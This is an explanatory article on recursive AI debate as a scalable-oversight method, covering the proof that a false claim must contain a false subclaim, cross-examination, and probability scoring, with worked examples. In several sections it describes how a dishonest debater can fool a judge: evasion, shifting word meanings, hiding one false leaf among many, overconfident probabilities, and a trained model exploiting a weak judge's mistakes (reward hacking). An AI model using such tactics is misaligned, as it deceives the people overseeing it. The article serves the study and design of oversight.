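# Letting the opponent choose the branch in recursive AI debate, and why a false claim must contain a false subclaim

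## What is a recursive debate, and what does the challenger choose?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AIs argue about an answer, and a judge decides which one has won. In a recursive debate, one AI breaks the answer into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and the next round is about that claim alone. The rounds continue until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide without help.

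The *defender* is the AI that makes the claim and breaks it into subclaims. The *challenger* is its opponent, and the *judge* is a person or a model standing in for one. (Theoretical papers usually name the two debaters Alice and Bob.) Debate is mainly used in training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. If the method works, a model that learns to win debates should also learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's scrutiny.

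### Why two AIs rather than one

Relying on a single expert is already a problem among people. In *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine a physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist has much more reason to sound plausible than to be right. An AI that learns from human approval is in the same position once it knows more than the people judging it.

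A second physicist, paid only when the first one loses, would look for mistakes and try to explain them in terms the layperson can follow. OpenAI's public announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares it to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The paper that proposed the method, Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), prefers a comparison to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's opening move is good, but can have a second copy of the program play against the first and count the score when the game ends. The game is a single path through an enormous tree of possible games, but its result is still evidence about the opening move because both players were strong and trying to win.

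All this assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others, and recent experiments support this view.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single AI argued for one side. This supports the basic idea of debate, though the judges were still far from reliable, since guessing would score 50%. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most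 settings.

One reason for such mixed results may be that an opponent helps only if it knows something the judge does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairs is a small sample.

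Debate also helps somewhat when it supplies the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The team had to limit the critic's length because, without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing more.

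None of these three studies used recursion. They suggest that a judge can learn from opposition, but they don't show whether a debate can reduce a very large question to a small one and still get the right answer.

### The parts of a recursive debate

Suppose an AI agent has carried out a social science study that depends on the claim that a statistical assumption is justified. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the terms used in current theory. The defender supports the claim with a *decomposition*, which is a list of subclaims with an answer to each. Here, each subclaim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption. Before the debate begins, everyone agrees on an *aggregation rule*, which turns these answers into an answer to the original claim. In this case the rule might be a majority vote among the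 papers. The simplest rule is that the claim is true if all its subclaims are true.

In symbols, let the claim be x, the subclaims y₁, …, y_q, and the defender's answers z₁, …, z_q. An aggregation rule M must meet one condition:

if every zᵢ is the correct answer to yᵢ, then M(x, y, z) is the correct answer to x.

The defender loses immediately if the answers do not yield the claim under the rule, or if the rule does not allow the decomposition, for instance because people cannot readily see that it is valid. Otherwise, the two sides debate whether the answers are correct.

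A *branch* is one subclaim and everything the defender would say to support it, including the subclaims under it, the subclaims under those, and so on. The lowest subclaims are the *leaf claims*, which the judge can decide directly. The *width* of the debate, q, is the number of subclaims in each decomposition, and the *depth*, d, is the number of rounds of decomposition before a leaf. A full tree therefore has q^d leaves. If the width is ten and the depth is five, the judge looks at one leaf out of 100,000.

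The defender produces only the branches that the challenger asks about, so nobody has to write down the whole tree. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers on the OpenAI experiments, described this arrangement in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She said that one debater has a tree in mind, and the other walks through it looking for a flawed leaf.

Debates about practical work can be less formal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that has submitted a large software change. The challenger says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The challenger picks one step, a call to a software library, and denies that the library behaves as the defender says. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger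 replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

Whoever wins that last, narrow round wins the entire debate. People usually judge an argument by weighing everything each side has said, but Barnes and colleagues wanted to avoid this because non-experts are bad at comparing the overall strength of two large arguments. The rule is harsh, since a defender can lose the debate over one bad subclaim, no matter how many good ones they offer or how confident they sound.

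### A debate about prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate recursion with a defender who claims that there are nine primes up to 20. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and there are eight up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose the judge has time to check five numbers but not all twenty.

The challenger first decides whether to dispute the claim. It does, and gives its own answer, eight. The defender then has to say where its nine primes are. It claims five among the numbers up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. These add up to nine, so the challenger can't object to the decomposition itself and has to choose a half. The count for the upper half is correct, but the lower half contains only four primes, so the challenger picks the lower half and answers "four".

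From here on the debate is only about the numbers up to 10, and the upper half drops out. The defender must find five primes where there are four. It asserts that two of them lie between 5 and 10, which leaves three for the numbers up to 5. The three are genuine: 2, 3 and 5. So the challenger chooses again, disputes the subclaim about the numbers between 5 and 10, and says that there is only one prime among them. (In the original example it first makes the defender specify that "between" means above 5 and up to 10, so that 5 cannot count twice.)

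The judge checks 6 through 10 and finds one prime, 7. The defender loses both the round and the claim about 20, although the judge never examined a number above 10.

The outcome depended on the challenger's two choices of branch. If it had disputed the upper half, the defender could have split the four primes into 11 and 13 on one side and 17 and 19 on the other, and won even though its claim was false. A challenger that chose by coin toss in each round would have reached the false leaf one time in four.

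The defender could have moved the error by claiming four primes in the lower half and five in the upper, but could not remove it as long as the two numbers had to add up to nine. Even a defender with a true claim can lose by splitting it wrongly. The answer "eight, of which five are in the lower half and three in the upper" has a correct total but two false parts, so a challenger could win against it.

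In their example, Barnes and colleagues write only that "we choose" the disputed point to pursue. They had not settled who should choose, though their rules at the time gave the choice to the dishonest debater as a precaution. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already described a version in which the challenger chooses, also with primes, but for ranges far too large to search. The defender states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. The challenger picks the half whose count is false, the defender splits that half, and this repeats until a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to test whether that last number is prime.

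Each round halves the range, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the debate the judge must inspect grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

### From free text to explicit recursion

The basic game in the 2018 proposal had much less structure than the prime-counting example. Two agents would state their answers and then take turns making short statements in ordinary language, up to some limit, and the judge would read the exchange and pick a winner. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes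 only two weeks. No rule makes them stay on the subject of passports, but Irving and colleagues expected well-trained agents to keep to a single line of argument, because changing arguments would be admitting defeat.

When OpenAI's researchers tried debates of this kind in 2019, with people in all the roles, this did not reliably happen. At first, debaters made statements of up to 350 characters and paid online workers judged them. The debates were still unreliable with more capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Barnes and colleagues attributed this largely to evasion. The dishonest debater ignored questions, complained that they were too vague to answer, or raised new ones to take control of the conversation. In a debate about melting ice, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of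 the ice varied. The dishonest one understood the question but asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the two sides often just repeated the most attractive parts of their arguments in slightly different words.

So the team wrote rules to determine the subject of each round. In each round, both debaters supported their positions with two to four short claims, and each could object to the other's. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection then became the whole subject of the next round, up to a fixed limit on the number of rounds, and the judge decided the debate on the last round. A debater can still be evasive within a round, but it can no longer lead the debate away from the point in dispute. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December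 2020, list evasiveness as the problem this structure was meant to solve. They also mention other ways to choose the next subject, such as picking at random between the two debaters' proposals.

Explicit recursion makes it possible to hold a dishonest defender to one weak point. This protects the judge only if two more things are true. First, there must be a weak point to find. If true subclaims would establish the claim, then a false claim must have at least one false subclaim, which follows from a short logical proof. Second, an honest challenger must know enough to identify that subclaim. This is trivial with primes up to 20, but not in general. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 theorem needs a challenger who can determine directly which of the defender's subclaims are flawed, which may take far more computation than the defender needed to write them.

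## Why must a false claim contain a false subclaim?

The proof assumes only that the aggregation rule M returns the correct answer to the claim when all the subclaim answers are correct. If some of them are wrong, a rule that meets this condition may return a wrong answer or, by luck, the right one, as it did with the split of eight primes into five and three.

Now take a defender whose answer to the claim x is wrong.

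1. The defender's answers z₁, …, z_q have to yield its answer to x under the rule, or it loses on the spot. So M(x, y, z) is the wrong answer.
2. If all the zᵢ were correct, M(x, y, z) would be the correct answer, by the condition.
3. M(x, y, z) can't be both, so at least one zᵢ is wrong.

In one line of a longer proof, Li and colleagues write B for the set of subclaims that the defender answers wrongly and show that B can't be empty. They add that correcting every answer in B would reverse the output of M. The number of wrong answers needed to change the output depends on the rule.

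The proof shows that the defender gave a wrong answer about some subclaim, either by asserting a false one or by denying a true one. "False subclaim" is shorthand for both cases, since defenders mostly assert the subclaims they list.

### All must be true, or most must be true

If the rule is that every subclaim must be true, a claim is guaranteed to be true when all its subclaims are. So if the claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false, though it may be only one out of a hundred.

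The formal definition requires slightly more than this. If a rule returns "false" whenever any subclaim is false, the claim must actually be false in all those cases. Everyday arguments often fail this requirement, because people give bad reasons for true conclusions. The proof doesn't depend on it, because it only needs the claim to be true whenever all its subclaims are true.

The result is less obvious with a majority rule. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of the subclaims A, B and C are true. The defender asserts the claim, but it is false, so at most one subclaim is true. The defender can say that all three are true, or that only two are, such as A and B. The table lists the subclaims the defender gets wrong in each case.

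| Really true | Wrong if the defender says A, B and C are true | Wrong if the defender says only A and B are true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | A, B, C | A, B |
| A | B, C | B |
| B | A, C | A |
| C | A, B | A, B, C |

There is at least one error in every cell. A defender who asserts all three subclaims must be wrong about two or more of them, while one who asserts only A and B can get away with a single error. (In the bottom right cell, the error about C runs the other way: C is true and the defender denies it.)

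### From the top claim down to a leaf

This argument covers one round. In the next round, the false subclaim becomes the claim, the defender breaks it down, and the same three steps show that the new list also contains a wrong answer.

The full proof uses induction on the number of rounds left to show that an unbroken path of false claims leads from any false claim to a false leaf. With no rounds left, the false claim is itself a leaf. Now suppose the result holds for claims with k rounds left, and take a false claim with k + 1 rounds left. At least one of its subclaims is false. That subclaim has k rounds left, so such a path leads from it to a false leaf. Adding the original claim to the top of that path completes the step. In a debate of depth d, the path consists of d + 1 false claims, one at each level.

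The defender doesn't have to fix the tree in advance. It can invent each decomposition after seeing which subclaim the challenger has picked, and the argument applies to any decomposition it produces.

In Li and colleagues' model, the correct answer to a leaf claim is defined as the answer the judge would give, so "true" higher in the tree means "what follows from the judge's verdicts on the leaves". The proof shows that a false claim leads to a leaf the judge would reject, but logic can't settle whether the judge's verdicts are right about the world.

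### Halving a long computation

Irving and colleagues (2018) and Barnes and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to long computations. A computation passes through a series of states. The defender claims that it leads from state X to state Z, and must then name Y, the state halfway through. If X led to Y and Y led to Z, X would lead to Z. So if X does not lead to Z, at least one of those two subclaims is false.

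For example, a computation starts with the number 1 and, at each step, triples it and keeps only the last two digits. The sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43. After 1,024 steps the number is 81, but the defender claims that it is 1.

The true number at step 512 is 41. If the defender gives that number, the first half is right but the second half is wrong, because another 512 steps lead from 41 to 81. If it gives 61, the second half is right, because 61 leads to 1 in 512 steps, but the first half is wrong. Any other number makes both halves wrong, so none of the hundred possible midpoints makes both halves right.

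Suppose the defender gives the true number every time. The challenger then disputes the later half in each round, and after ten rounds of halving, the disputed stretch has shrunk from 1,024 steps to 1. The last midpoint is step 1,023, where the number is 27, so the defender has to claim that one more step turns 27 into 1. The judge triples 27 and gets 81, not 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this in general terms in their paper on prover-estimator debate. A claim about 2^k consecutive steps of a computation is true exactly when two claims about 2^(k−1) steps are both true. The width is two, and the depth for T steps is log₂ T. As with the prime counts, doubling the length adds only one round.

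The defender can also state every step of the computation at once. In their paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a circuit of logic gates that each combine two bits into one. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. If there were no such gate, the final output would be correct. The judge reads the gate's location, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. The drawback is that the defender has to write out the entire computation, whereas with halving it names one midpoint per round.

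This argument requires each step to have exactly one correct result. Irving and colleagues note that their version for simulations works only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning it involves no chance. If steps are random, the same X can lead to several states, and two honest people could disagree about Y.

People who use the method commercially have found that even ordinary computing can fail this requirement. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to disputes over the training of neural networks. A client pays two companies to run the same training program, and they return different models. Both started from the same point, so there must be a first step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. A referee finds that step, then finds the first operation within it on which the companies differ, and recomputes only that operation.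 This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and it shows that at least one company made a mistake or cheated.

Arun and colleagues credit the basic idea, including the halving, to a 2013 paper by Canetti and colleagues. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), competing providers already use one of the protocols in that paper commercially. Arun and colleagues drop the halving because the companies send only short digital fingerprints of their saved models, fewer than 100 at a time, and it is quicker to compare the whole batch to find the first mismatch.

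Arun and colleagues had more trouble making honest companies agree. Different hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest runs of the same program may produce different models. They had to write a software library that makes all hardware perform the operations in the same order. Claims in ordinary language will need much more care than this, because they can be vague or only probable.

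### When true subclaims support a false claim

The proof fails at its second step if the subclaims do not imply the claim. The defender can then support a false claim with subclaims that are all true.

A defender falsely claims that there are nine primes up to 20, because there are four from 1 to 10 and five from 7 to 20. Both counts are right (the five are 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), and four plus five is nine. But the ranges overlap, so the defender counts 7 twice. A challenger who can dispute only the two counts will lose whichever one it picks.

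Barnes and colleagues ran into the same problem in their physics debates. Dishonest debaters often broke the question down incorrectly and then made claims that were individually true. Overlapping ranges are easy to spot, but a layperson may not notice that someone has set up a physics problem badly.

Algorithmic debugging, which Ehud Shapiro proposed in 1982 as a way to find the fault in a program that has produced a wrong result, helps explain which part of the proof still holds in these cases. The debugger builds a tree with the final result at the top and, under each result, the intermediate results that went into it. It then shows the programmer one result at a time, and the programmer judges whether the program should have produced it. Correct intermediate results don't guarantee a correct final result here, because the fault the programmer is looking for is a piece of code that turns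 correct inputs into a wrong output.

Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, call a wrong result a *buggy node* if everything directly beneath it is correct. Their theorem is that any tree with a wrong result in it has at least one buggy node. The reasoning is again inductive. If a wrong result is not a buggy node, there is another wrong result directly beneath it, and the same reasoning applies to that one. The tree is finite, so this search must end at a buggy node.

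The same is true of a debate without the condition on M. A path of false claims still leads down from the top, but it may stop early, at a false claim whose subclaims are all true. Barnes and Christiano's definition of a flawed argument includes both endings. Either some claim does not follow from the claims beneath it, or one of the answers is plainly worse than the honest alternative.

### Making the inference a subclaim

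The usual repair is to let the challenger dispute the inference too. The defender adds one more subclaim to every list, which states that the others are enough:

y_{q+1}: if y₁, …, y_q are all true, then x is true.

The aggregation rule is now always "true if all are true". It meets the half of the condition that the proof needs, because if y₁ to y_q are true, and their truth implies x, then x is true. In the example with primes, the extra subclaim is that if there are four primes from 1 to 10 and five from 7 to 20, then there are nine up to 20. This is false, so the challenger picks it, and the next round is about the overlap between the two ranges.

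Li and colleagues rely instead on their ban on decompositions that people can't readily see are valid, and accept that it will exclude some valid ones. The ban keeps bad inferences out of the debate, but people then have to recognise a good inference without help. If the inference is itself a subclaim, the debaters can decompose it like any other.

The repair guarantees that there is a false subclaim, but that subclaim may be no easier to judge than the original claim. A defender could support "there are nine primes up to 20" with "7 is prime" and "if 7 is prime, there are nine primes up to 20". The first is true and trivial, and the second is just as hard to judge as the original claim. A defender who did this in every round would reach the last round without having simplified anything. Halving avoids this because each claim covers half as many steps as the one before. For other kinds of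 argument, the rules need another way to make the claims simpler, or the judge has to rule against defenders who end on a claim that is still too hard to decide.

OpenAI's 2019 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano introduced OpenAI's version of the repair by adding a standard question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which debater's answer to the main question is better? They call this "meta-debate". If the dishonest debater's statements are all correct but misleading, the honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why they are misleading.

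This condition is weaker than implication because the answers in a round only have to favour one side, not prove it right. That suits most real questions better than strict logic does, and a similar proof still works. If the defender has answered the smaller questions correctly, and its main answer is the better one in light of those answers, then its main answer is the better one. So if its main answer is the worse one, the defender must be wrong about either a smaller question or the standard question of whether the smaller answers favour its main answer.

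But the standard question is awkward for the judge, because asking which answer is better, given everything in the round, comes close to the broad comparison of two arguments that recursion was supposed to make unnecessary. The debaters will usually have to break the question down further before a layperson can answer it reliably. Barnes and colleagues also noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack the other side's framework and not present their own. Meta-debate gives honest debaters a place to make that attack, but it may not make the attack more convincing.

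### One false leaf or a thousand

The proof shows that at least one subclaim is false, but not how many are. In the tripling example, a defender who gives the true number at every midpoint has one false leaf out of 1,024, the step from 27 to 1. A defender of the same false claim who answers "1" at every midpoint has 1,024 false leaves, because tripling 1 never gives 1. A challenger that chose halves by coin toss would beat the second defender every time and the first about once in 1,024 debates.

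Barnes and Christiano show that a defender can reduce the errors to a single leaf for any false claim F, and can do so without knowing which leaf it is. The defender picks some statement A and asserts two things:

(1) A
(2) A implies F

Here "A implies F" means only that it is not the case that A is true and F is false. If A is true, (2) is false and (1) is true. If A is false, it is the other way round. The defender then brings in a new statement B and supports (1) with two more subclaims:

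(1.1) B implies A
(1.2) (B implies A) implies A

It supports (2) in the same way with another statement, C. Exactly one of the four subclaims at this level is false, and which one depends on whether A, B and C are true. After d rounds there are 2^d leaves, only one of which is false. If the defender uses statements that it thinks are as likely to be true as false, it doesn't know where the false leaf is either. The repair doesn't prevent this, because each of these decompositions already includes its own inference as a subclaim.

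Philosophers of science call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A physicist can only test hypotheses as a group. If the prediction fails, at least one of them must be wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one ought to be changed" (Duhem, quoted in Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020, *Duhem's problem revisited*). A physicist can then test the hypotheses in other combinations, but the challenger in a recursive debate gets one choice per round, and if it picks a true subclaim, the defender can win with a false claim.

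## What if the subclaims are ambiguous or only probable?

The proof works for subclaims like "there are four primes up to 10", which have one meaning and are either true or false. Most claims people would want an AI to defend are less clear-cut. When Barnes and colleagues made their debates recursive, dishonest debaters could no longer change the subject, so they began shifting the meanings of their words.

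### Two meanings of "the iceberg"

One of the physics puzzles in the 2019 debates concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. (Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside.) The argument has two parts:

(1) X: the iceberg's displacement increases.
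(2) X implies Y: if its displacement increases, the water spills over.

The conclusion is false. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it makes no difference to the water level. If the iceberg contains 9 kg of ice, 9 litres of it are under water, of which perhaps 7 are ice and 2 are air. Once water replaces the air, the ice sinks until 9 litres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 9 litres instead of 7, but the ice and air together already displaced 9 litres before the air escaped.

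So the truth of each part depends on what "the iceberg" means:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | (1) Its displacement increases | (2) If so, the water spills over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the ice | True | False |
| The ice and the air | False | True |

Each row contains a false subclaim, as the proof requires. But the challenger has to choose a branch before the defender has to choose a meaning. The defender says it meant only the ice if the challenger disputes (1), and the ice and the air if the challenger disputes (2). Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

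Recursion makes the trick easier, because taking one piece out of an argument removes the context that showed what its words meant. The challenger can try to explain that the defender used the phrase differently a round earlier, but this did not work reliably when debaters had only 250 characters per argument. The judge also couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, since honest debaters inevitably say ambiguous things too.

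### Meanings too long to write down

If a subclaim has only two possible meanings, the challenger can ask which one the defender intends and then choose a branch. This stops working when the exact meaning is too long for the judge to read.

Barnes and colleagues show this by halving a long computation. In the tripling example, every state was a two-digit number, so the defender could state the midpoint exactly. Suppose instead that each state has a million bits, far more than the whole debate can contain. The defender can now describe the midpoint only loosely.

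The challenger can handle ambiguous subclaims in the first round, when both sides know the starting state and the claimed final state exactly. The starting state leads to only one midpoint and, if the computation can run backwards, only one midpoint leads to the claimed final state. Because the claim is false, these two midpoints differ in at least one bit. The challenger asks for the value of that bit and disputes the half of the computation that is inconsistent with the answer.

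After a round or two, the defender has only loosely described the states at both ends of the disputed stretch. A huge number of midpoints may fit some reading of the beginning, and a huge number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. Each question settles one bit, so after a thousand questions the defender can still fill in the other 999,000 bits to suit whichever half the challenger attacks.

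### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first hoped to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. In the AXRP interview, she said this was unworkable because an opponent could always ask about something that wasn't on the list. Christiano seems to have mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the opponent's question to a version of the debater that did not know what had happened later in the debate.

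In *cross-examination*, the system saves a copy of the defender when it makes a statement, and the challenger can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the challenger has chosen, so it can't adapt its answer accordingly. Under the 2019 rules, questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. The challenger could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who did not have to read the rest.

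In the iceberg debate, the challenger asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If the copy consistently answers "only the ice", the challenger disputes (2) and points out that more ice under water does not mean more total displacement. If it consistently answers "the ice and the air", the challenger disputes (1), because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the defender then switches to the other meaning, the challenger quotes the copy's answer.

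Inconsistent answers are themselves evidence. If a copy picks one of the two meanings by coin toss, it will give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts, so the challenger can almost always show the judge a contradiction.

The defender might also refuse to answer, or say that neither meaning is right. The challenger can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the evasive replies. A defender who never commits to a claim should not be able to rely on it later. But Barnes and colleagues thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

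Cross-examination also deals with states too long to write out. The challenger can ask copies from the start of the debate for any bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation. The challenger can then halve the computation as before until the debate is about one false step and the few bits it involves. If the defender keeps to the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the defender changes a bit to make the step look right, the challenger asks the copies for that bit and shows the judge the mismatch.

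To do this, the challenger has to know how the copies will answer. Barnes told Filan that the challenger should know, because the two debaters would be copies of one model and would share its internal computations. A reader of the 2019 account objected that even identical debaters may know different things if each focuses on its own side of the argument. Another reader, discussing a version for human teams, worried that an opponent could hurt honest debaters by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates would answer it differently.

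Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can easily question an earlier version of a language model by removing the later messages and asking the same model. Human debaters needed substitutes. One was to rewind the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, which relied on good faith. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, though these are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

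### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly expands what debate can settle. Debate between ideal players can settle any problem in PSPACE without it. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends this to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

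The limit at PSPACE exists because the judge reads the entire debate. Anyone with enough memory for one transcript could work out who should win by trying every possible debate in turn. Saved copies remove this limit because they can answer questions about an argument too long for any transcript. Complexity theorists already knew of a similar jump from PSPACE to NEXP when a judge questions two all-powerful witnesses in separate rooms instead of just one.

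Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, explains that such results mean a human judge can trust an optimally playing model's answer to any problem in the class, even if the judge can't verify it. One commenter on the post replied that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard, so arguments that assume optimal play don't establish the safety of real machines. Another thought it was still useful to know what would happen under optimal play. Both points seem right, but the objection matters more here. Barnes told Filan that it would be totally unreasonable to assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

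A more modest gain does not depend on that assumption. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied honest debaters who need only slightly more computing time than the original task takes. In their halving protocol, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses, because the judge has to deal with entire states. In their protocol with cross-examination it does not, because the judge checks only a single location. (In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the word "cross-examination" more loosely and apply it to their protocol for circuits, which needs no saved copies.)

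Training could still be a problem, because a dishonest defender needs its saved copies to agree with one another but also needs to surprise the challenger, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If they settle on rock, their opponents can predict it and play paper. If they each choose at random, they match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues therefore think that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always do better by changing its strategy. In that case, training may produce strange behaviour or never settle down.

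Later work has not resolved this. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol built on probability estimates, does not use cross-examination. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists restoring cross-examination as an open problem.

### A hundred subclaims that are each 99% likely

Even a claim with a clear meaning may be neither plainly true nor plainly false. Barnes and Christiano mention "the King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. They avoid the difficulty by having the debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better. This helps with sentences like that one, but not when the debaters don't know the facts.

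Suppose a claim is true only if 100 independent subclaims are all true, and each subclaim is 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The claim is probably false, even though any subclaim the challenger disputes is almost certainly true.

The proof still holds, but an honest challenger may only be able to say that each subclaim is 99% likely. For the claim itself to be 99% likely, each subclaim would have to be about 99.99% likely. The judge would then have to tell 99% from 99.99%, which most people can't do for a claim about physics. Arguments can also have flaws that nobody can locate even when chance isn't involved.

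### Why rewarding wins favours overconfidence

If debaters can state probabilities, the judge needs a way to compare them. Barnes and Christiano show that if the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, training a model to win as often as possible would teach it to exaggerate. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

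Their solution is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. The rule they suggest measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. A debater who gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of −log₂ p. The table shows the result over 100 claims, of which 98 are true.

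| Stated probability | Wins | Penalty for each true claim | Penalty for each false claim | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 2 | 0.03 | 5.64 | 14.1 |
| 99.99% | 98 | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 26.6 |

The overconfident debater wins 98 times by very small margins, but it loses far more points in its two losses than it gains from those wins. Honesty is therefore the better strategy if training maximises the average score instead of the number of wins.

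The judge still has to be very precise. If the honest debater says 99.99% and the dishonest one says 96%, this rule favours the honest debater only when the judge is at least 99.3% sure that the claim is true. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out parts of two honest arguments in their physics debates, each with about 30 subclaims at that point, the largest disagreement over any leaf claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

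### Conditioning on earlier answers

Giving each subclaim its own probability can hide what the challenger knows. Suppose the defender's argument needs both A and B, and the challenger is sure they aren't both true but doesn't know which is false. If it assigns each a probability of 50%, it appears to accept a 25% chance that both are true.

Barnes and Christiano therefore ask both debaters to answer each of the defender's questions assuming that the defender's earlier answers are right. The challenger can then say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, B is 0% likely. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0 = 0, which matches what the challenger believes. The disagreement is now also easy to see, because the defender has to say that B is likely given A, while the challenger says it is impossible.

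This makes a great difference with 100 subclaims, because the 37% figure depended on their independence. In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, the subclaims "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on are each 99% likely, but they can't all be true. If the challenger conditions each answer on the ones before it, the probability that the ticket loses falls from 99% for ticket 1 to 50% for ticket 99 and 0% for ticket 100. At the other extreme, if the 100 subclaims are either all true or all false, there is a 99% chance that they are all true.

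In real arguments, it is often hard to tell how far the subclaims depend on one another. UK AISI worries that a defender could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Ten papers support a claim much less strongly if they all analyse the same data, and a judge who misses this will be too confident.

### Disputing the probabilities themselves

A statement such as "this is 75% likely" can be right or wrong, so a version of the proof still applies. Suppose the defender gives a probability for each step of an argument, conditional on the steps before it. If the probability it calculates from these for the conclusion is wrong, at least one of the step probabilities must be wrong, and the challenger can dispute it.

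Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use this idea to handle uncertain human judgements. The defender works through a task and, at each step, states the probability of a result given the results so far. The debaters then draw the result at random with that probability. The draw uses numbers from isolated copies of both debaters, so neither side can rig it. The challenger can stop at any step and dispute the stated probability.

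One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender excludes a study because of a flaw in its methods and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would agree about the flaw. If the challenger disputes this, a group of raters examines the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The raters don't have to look at any other step.

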